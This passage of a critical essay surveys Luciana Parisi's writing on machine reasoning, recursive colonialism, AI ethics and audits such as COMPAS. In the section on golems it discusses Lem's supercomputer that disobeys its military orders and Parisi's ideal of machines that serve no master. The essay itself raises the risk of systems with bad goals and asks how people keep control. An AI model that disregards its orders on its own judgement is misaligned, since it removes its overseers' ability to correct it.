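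The article distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction finds a rule by generalising from many wet streets. Abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is guessing from a wet street that it has rained. Parisi values abduction most because it proposes an explanation that the evidence does not contain.

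Early AI relied on deduction from symbols, and Parisi thinks its failure led many theorists to give up on reason altogether. She responds mainly to N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who argues that people and technical systems share a "nonconscious" form of cognition. Hayles attributes this cognition to trading algorithms, because they take in data and make quick decisions, but not to hammers. Parisi accepts much of this as a description but worries about its political implications. Companies already profile and steer people through correlations that nobody has to understand, and she thinks a critic who celebrates thought without reason ends up endorsing this practice.

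She therefore looked for programs that reason towards explanations. ARCHIMEDES manipulates geometrical diagrams and uses the results to help demonstrate the Pythagorean theorem. SOLAR works on networks with missing links and proposes causes that could fill the gaps. Unlike Omega, these programs are evidence that computation can form hypotheses. But they work largely with symbols and background knowledge supplied by their designers, and they are quite different from the systems that rank posts or trade shares. Parisi was also cautious, writing that automated cognition "cannot yet account for some key functions of reasoning", in particular a practical grasp of the rules by which it operates.

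The article also makes a social argument, based on the pragmatist view that rules of reasoning grow out of shared practices. Machines learn from data that record what people do, so their reasoning is social from the start. For Parisi, a general artificial intelligence would be spread across people and machines. This is plausible for systems trained on human activity, though it leaves open who decides how the machines use the data.

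### Alien reason and the tool

In *Instrumentality or the Time of Inhuman Thinking*, Parisi rejects the Singularity, the idea that artificial intelligence will overtake human intelligence and replace or absorb it. She rejects it because it assumes that machines are means to an end, as does the view that AI is a mere tool. Both views define the machine by its relation to a human master, as a servant that either obeys or takes the master's place.

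Her alternative might be called alien reason. "The Alien Subject of AI", published in 2019, three years after she gave a keynote under that title, concerns a machine intelligence that neither imitates the human subject nor serves it. "Xeno-Patterning", from the same year, takes its prefix from the Greek for stranger. In it, according to the abstract on Duke University's list of her works, she asks how to restore "alienness in machine thinking beyond a master pattern that knows it all". "Alien" here refers to reasoning that develops from a machine's own limits and errors and arrives at rules nobody wrote for it.

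Parisi uses the term "instrumentality" for what a tool itself adds to thought. *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* (Parisi, 2019) begins with the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who complained that philosophers ignored the media they worked in. It then turns to Martin Heidegger, who thought that cybernetics had turned thinking into rule-based efficiency and ended philosophy in its old form. Heidegger also saw an opening for a new task of thinking, and Parisi wants to include machines in that task. "Transcendental" is Immanuel Kant's word for the conditions that make knowledge possible, and Parisi counts instruments among them.

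A line from Whitehead that Parisi and Portanova had quoted in 2011 explains the idea more simply. In algebra, he wrote, "the manipulation of the algebraical symbols does your reasoning for you". A student who follows the rules can reach a result that neither the student nor the teacher foresaw. The notation contributes to the thinking, and mathematicians with a different notation might have found different things. This idea of instrumentality is persuasive, and it requires neither a conscious machine nor an incomputable number.

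The political consequences are less clear. An instrument can shape thought and still serve its owner's purposes, as a bank's trading algorithm does. With the curator and theorist Antonia Majaca, Parisi argued in "The Incomputable and Instrumental Possibility" (2016) that constant recalculation of data can "guarantee the possibility of discovering something new". But the discovery may simply be a better way to sell things. Parisi and Portanova had warned in 2011 that capitalism could exploit soft thought, and in *Critical Computation* Parisi granted that indeterminacy "does not guarantee" automation's freedom from capital. Parisi and Majaca continued their work together in The Incomputable, a project Majaca directed at Graz University of Technology from 2017 to 2020, with Terranova as a partner.

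## Duke University and the work on AI, colonialism and philosophy, since 2019

Parisi joined Duke in 2019 as Visiting Professor of Literature and became Professor of Literature in 2020, a title she still held in 2026. According to Duke University, she belonged to the core graduate faculty in Computational Media, Arts and Cultures from 2019 to 2022 and has been Director of Undergraduate Studies in Literature since 2024.

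Parisi's political subject had mostly been capital, but in these years race and colonialism became central to her writing about computers. She argued that the idea of the machine as a mindless servant comes in large part from slavery, and that critics of AI often repeat this idea.

### The Critical Computation Bureau

Parisi has done much of this work with others. She co-founded the Critical Computation Bureau, whose other members are her earlier co-author Tiziana Terranova, Oana Pârvan, Brian D'Aquino and Ezekiel Dixon-Román, a scholar of quantification who was then at the University of Pennsylvania. They study what the political theorist Cedric Robinson called racial capitalism, the extraction of value from particular groups on the basis of race.

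EastEast's *Symposium on Recursive Colonialism to be Held Online* reported that the Bureau had planned a symposium in Naples but moved it online because of the pandemic. It ran from 1 to 12 December 2020, with money from Duke and partners at Pennsylvania and the University of Naples "L'Orientale". The programme announced in Critical Computation Bureau's *Recursive Colonialism, Artificial Intelligence, and Speculative Computation* (2020) included talks, screenings and music, and Steve Goodman was among the participants.

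A year later the Bureau guest-edited an issue of the online art magazine *e-flux journal*, with eight dialogues that grew out of the symposium (summarised in e-flux Journal, 2021). In one, Pârvan and Martina Tazzioli argue that questionnaires presented to asylum seekers as a way to improve their situation mostly increase the system's control over them. Another is a conversation with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Parisi contributed two, one with the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva and one with Goodman.

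### What is recursive about colonialism?

In programming, a recursive procedure solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it. For example, it can sort a stack of exam papers by name by splitting the stack in two, sorting each half the same way, and merging the results. It keeps splitting until each stack holds a single paper, which needs no sorting. Programmers call this strategy "divide and conquer".

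In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, Parisi and Dixon-Román (2020) also use "recursion" to mean feedback, the return of a system's output as its input. Unlike the sorting procedure, which needs no new information from outside and comes to an end, a feedback system keeps adjusting to whatever happens. Their account of colonialism relies mainly on feedback. In it, a colonial order treats an unforeseen event, such as the 2020 pandemic, as the end of the world, and then restores itself in a new form.

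In Parisi and Dixon-Román's view, a particular idea of the human is restored. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that European thought mistook one kind of person, "Man", for humanity as a whole, and ranked everyone else by their distance from him. Drawing on Frantz Fanon, Wynter held that this ranking enters people's bodies and feelings, which makes it seem natural and helps perpetuate it. Parisi and Dixon-Román extend this idea to data and algorithms.

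Recursion does explain something about predictive policing, which Parisi mentions in her dialogue with Goodman. If police patrol one district more heavily, they record more offences there. A program trained on those records sends more patrols to the same district, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. An old inequality can persist in this way without anyone involved intending it. The explanation suggests a remedy, which is to stop treating recorded offences as a measure of crime.

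When applied to the whole of colonial history, recursion is closer to a comparison than a literal description, because Parisi and Dixon-Román never specify what serves as input and output from one century to the next. They write that each apocalypse brings "an even more intensified form of enslavement", which is hard to reconcile with the legal abolition of slavery in the nineteenth century. They could reply that forced labour and segregation outlived abolition, which is true but doesn't show that enslavement intensified.

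They also write that the "colonialist language" of divide and conquer in computing is no accident. But a sorting program divides the papers to put them back together, while an empire divides people to keep them apart. Their better evidence is Lisa Lowe's argument that capitalism expands by exploiting colonial divisions instead of making all labour and markets alike, though her argument doesn't depend on computing.

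### Many kinds of computation

Parisi and Dixon-Román propose cosmocomputation as a way out. They adapt it from the philosopher Yuk Hui's "cosmotechnics", the idea that every technology belongs to some culture's picture of the universe, so no technology is universal. Under cosmocomputation, cultures would change the logic of computing itself instead of adding local content to machines designed elsewhere.

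They use Parisi's earlier theme of the incomputable to argue that this is possible. From Turing's proof about halting, they conclude that a universal system of knowledge is also incomplete, and that people can transform it from within. This step is weak because Turing's theorem is about programs, not empires. The limit would also apply to any ordinary digital computer, whichever culture built it.

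Their most developed example is ludics, a theory the French logician Jean-Yves Girard published in 2001. In it, the meaning of a proof comes from how it interacts with other proofs, roughly as the meaning of a chess move depends on the replies to it. This is a real alternative to treating a proof as a list of symbols that follow fixed rules. But ludics came out of European mathematical logic, and the article gives no example of a non-Western cosmology that leads to a different kind of computing.

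The Bureau was more guarded in its introduction to e-flux Journal's *Dialogues on Recursive Colonialisms, Speculative Computation, and the Techno-social* (2021). Its members concede that cosmocomputation "still maintains the specter of whiteness" and worry that it could become another plea for multiculturalism. They also deny that it means retelling the history of technology starting from the colonies. This guards against nostalgia but removes the most obvious source of examples.

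### The argument with AI ethics

In *Data capitalism and the counter futures of ethics in artificial intelligence*, Dixon-Román and Parisi (2020) criticised the usual approaches to AI ethics, such as calls for companies to open their systems to inspection and for fairer representation of excluded groups. They think both overlook the ideas about knowledge that machines inherit from colonialism. They argue that data capitalism depends on what data can become, because its profits come from prediction. For example, a lender with perfectly representative records can still use them to decide in advance who is a bad risk.

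They claim that the assumptions behind debates about biased systems have "nothing to do with the technical machine". They argue that capital keeps pulling technology back into colonial patterns, although technology could support new ways of knowing. Instead of the usual remedies, they point to the indeterminacy within self-regulating systems, which might let people reinvent what counts as knowledge, though it is unclear how a regulator could apply this idea.

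The argument for the approach they criticise is that systems already in use harm identifiable people, and that this harm can be measured and reduced. *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) shares much of their hostility to extractive and undemocratic AI, but one of its aims is to "identify and mitigate predictable harms" before a system's release. COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why that matters. Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician, includes a 2016 audit of the score in his book on AI ethics. The audit, by Jeff Larson and other journalists, covered 7,214 defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the score had marked about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Defence lawyers can already use that finding. The journalists needed access to the scores to produce it,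 which is a good argument for transparency.

Audits have a limit, though, which supports Dixon-Román and Parisi's argument. Suppose police will rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A risk score flags 60 per cent of the people who will be rearrested in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group are rearrested. In the first group, it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not be rearrested. In the second, it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not be rearrested. A flagged person is equally likely to be rearrested in either group, but the rate of wrongful flags is 40 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second. Statistics cannot settle which kind of fairness a court should prefer, or why police arrest one group more often. Those are political and historical questions, though an audit was needed to make them hard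 to avoid.

### Masters, servants and golems

Parisi turned from ethicists to her fellow critical theorists in *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics*, a dialogue with Ferreira da Silva (Parisi and Ferreira da Silva, 2021). She describes two camps. One holds that algorithms have become the master, watching people and replacing judgement with calculation. The other, in which she places Terranova, wants to take over digital tools and use them for liberation. Parisi objects that both still see the machine as a servant, an objection she had also made to the Singularity.

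She supports this with Louis Chude-Sokei's history of Blackness and technology. Nineteenth-century writers compared enslaved people with automata, saying that both could work efficiently and imitate choices but could not originate ideas. Parisi finds the same picture in popular visions of AI as a "despotic automated Master" and as a failed human. Her alternative, techno-poethics, adapts Ferreira da Silva's term "poethics", a blend of "poetics" and "ethics". She uses it to describe machine reasoning that neither copies human creativity nor carries out human orders.

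The history is the strongest part of the argument because it shows that the language of obedient machines was never neutral. But it gives less reason to abandon the second camp, since workers who take over a scheduling program and use it to shorten their day have gained something, whatever the program's origins.

Ferreira da Silva declined to answer Parisi directly. She took three books of contemporary philosophy from her shelf and commented on a random paragraph from each. In all three she found the habits of thought that she and Parisi wanted to escape. She also cautioned that techno-poethics might simply replace one pair of opposites with another.

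Parisi comments most directly on the fear of runaway AI in her dialogue with Goodman, *Golemology, Machines of Flight, and SF Capital* (Parisi and Goodman, 2021). Goodman begins with the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that turns on its maker, and connects it with warnings about AI and existential risk. He then retells Stanisław Lem's story "Golem XIV", about a Pentagon supercomputer that loses interest in war, lectures on philosophy and finally falls silent. Parisi responds that the usual golem story casts the machine only as slave or tyrant, and that Lem's computer refuses both roles.

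This is a good criticism of the story, but it does not address the risk that a system with a badly chosen goal could do great damage without wanting to be anyone's master. A computer that ignores its orders is welcome when those orders are plans for nuclear attack, but much less welcome when it runs a hospital. In the dialogue, Parisi does not discuss how people might keep control of such systems, or when they should.

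Parisi is more concrete about labour, where the subordinates are undoubtedly people, unlike in the golem story. Companies rely on workers who label images and correct a system's mistakes, and she calls these workers the human "hidden in the loop". Her example is *The Cleaning of Emotional Data*, a work by the artist Elisa Giardina Papa about people who teach machines to classify feelings.

Her technical example is less successful. She says that image-recognition networks combine the texture of elephant skin with a cat and so imagine things outside existing categories. She seems to be referring to a well-known 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. The researchers made the picture of a cat with elephant skin themselves, and networks tended to label it an elephant. The networks were using texture to choose from a fixed list of categories, which is almost the opposite of inventing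 a new one.

### Philosophy and the servant machine

Parisi extends the argument about servants to philosophy. In the 2021 interview, Parisi wants philosophers to think with the logic of algorithms, and both Parisi and Morgan avoid the familiar remedy of setting poetry or creativity against calculation. Parisi says that taking algorithms' operations seriously requires a kind of belief. *Networks of Belief*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the interview, describes a more ordinary kind of belief, in which people trust a fitness tracker because it seems to know their bodies better than they do, and buy a voice assistant despite knowing what it does to their privacy. Parisi's version requires more thought, but anyone who adopts it still needs a way to tell when an algorithm is wrong.

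In *Recursive philosophy and negative machines*, Parisi (2022) asks what remains of philosophy once prediction from data replaces reflection on concepts. Some critics fear that cybernetics has replaced philosophy. Others think that philosophy and automation shape each other, and that only this partnership can challenge colonial capital. Parisi objects that both sides leave in place what the French thinker François Laruelle called the philosophical decision. Roughly, philosophy divides the world, for instance into thought and the things thought about, and then claims the authority to judge that division. On Parisi's account, philosophy also needs a medium that carries thought but has no thought of its own.

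Her model for this is Jordan Peele's film *Get Out* (2017), in which a wealthy white family transplants white people's minds into Black people's bodies. When the hero, a photographer named Chris, takes a flash photo of one of the victims, the man's nose bleeds and the transplanted mind loses control. Parisi had discussed the scene with Goodman, treating the flash as a machine interrupting the master's thinking. In the article she uses the film to argue that philosophy treats its instruments as the family treats those bodies.

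The film has its force because the audience knows the victim had a mind of his own before anyone operated on him. The comparison fails here, because whether a computer has anything comparable to suppress is the question at issue, which the film can't be used to settle. Parisi can fairly say that slaveholders compared slaves to machines long before she drew the comparison, but that history is a reason to distrust comparing machines to slaves as well as slaves to machines.

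She returned to the question of machine minds in *Negative Aesthetics* (Parisi, 2023), which begins with news reports that AI is sentient. These were probably the 2022 reports about a Google engineer who believed that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings. Parisi uses them to ask what counts as art after computation, and whether machines can make art without intensifying the trends that capital has programmed into them.

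In November 2023 Parisi discussed a book by Stamatia Portanova, with whom she had developed the idea of soft thought. In the transcript, *Whose Time Is It?* (Portanova, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), Parisi says that AI's alienness carries "the marker of the dispossessed", and connects AI with mineral extraction, data farms and "surrogate workers". She also presses Portanova on machines that correct and transform themselves. Western thought has prized self-correction in its own ideal person, she says, so a self-aware machine might only repeat that ideal. The same question applies equally to her own hopes for machines that revise their rules.

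### Noise, rebellion and an unfinished book

In *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (e-flux Journal, 2019), Hui had already explained that an accident can wreck a simple mechanism, but a recursive system needs accidents because it develops by absorbing them. He gives living organisms and machine learning as examples. If colonialism is recursive in this sense, unpredictability may strengthen it rather than undo it.

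Dixon-Román and Parisi (2025) take up this difficulty in *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics*. They now say that Hui's diversity of technologies "may not be enough" to escape a recursive order built on war and extraction, and they turn to the politics of noise. In information theory, noise means interference with a signal. For them, it also marks the continuing rebellion of dispossessed people, which the system must tame but can never cancel. They call the corresponding practice "negpoethics", short for "negative-political-ethics".

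This improves on the 2020 argument because it locates resistance in people rather than mainly in the limits of logic. It still needs a test to distinguish noise that a system can use from noise that threatens it. Someone who clicks on videos at random gives a recommendation program more data to learn from, while data labellers who go on strike withhold work it needs. The strike looks much more like rebellion, and it depends more on organisation than on unpredictability.

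*Recursive apocalypse* (Dixon-Roman, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to current politics. Four of the Bureau's five members co-wrote the six-page article, which treats fascism as part of recursive colonialism and the worldwide deployment of AI as its latest intensification. It again proposes cosmocomputation as a basis for resistance. In 2026 it was still the newest journal article on Duke's list.

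Parisi has been working on a third book, *Automating Philosophy*. Her description of the project has changed over the years. A biography published with her *Artificial Critique* mentions a monograph on the history of automated reasoning, while Duke's current profile describes a form of critique that starts from "inhuman intelligence and cosmocomputations". On 14 September 2023, in an online dialogue with Orit Halpern and Romi Ron, she presented the *Get Out* article, which the University of Sheffield identifies as part of the book. Duke still lists *Automating Philosophy* as forthcoming, without a date.
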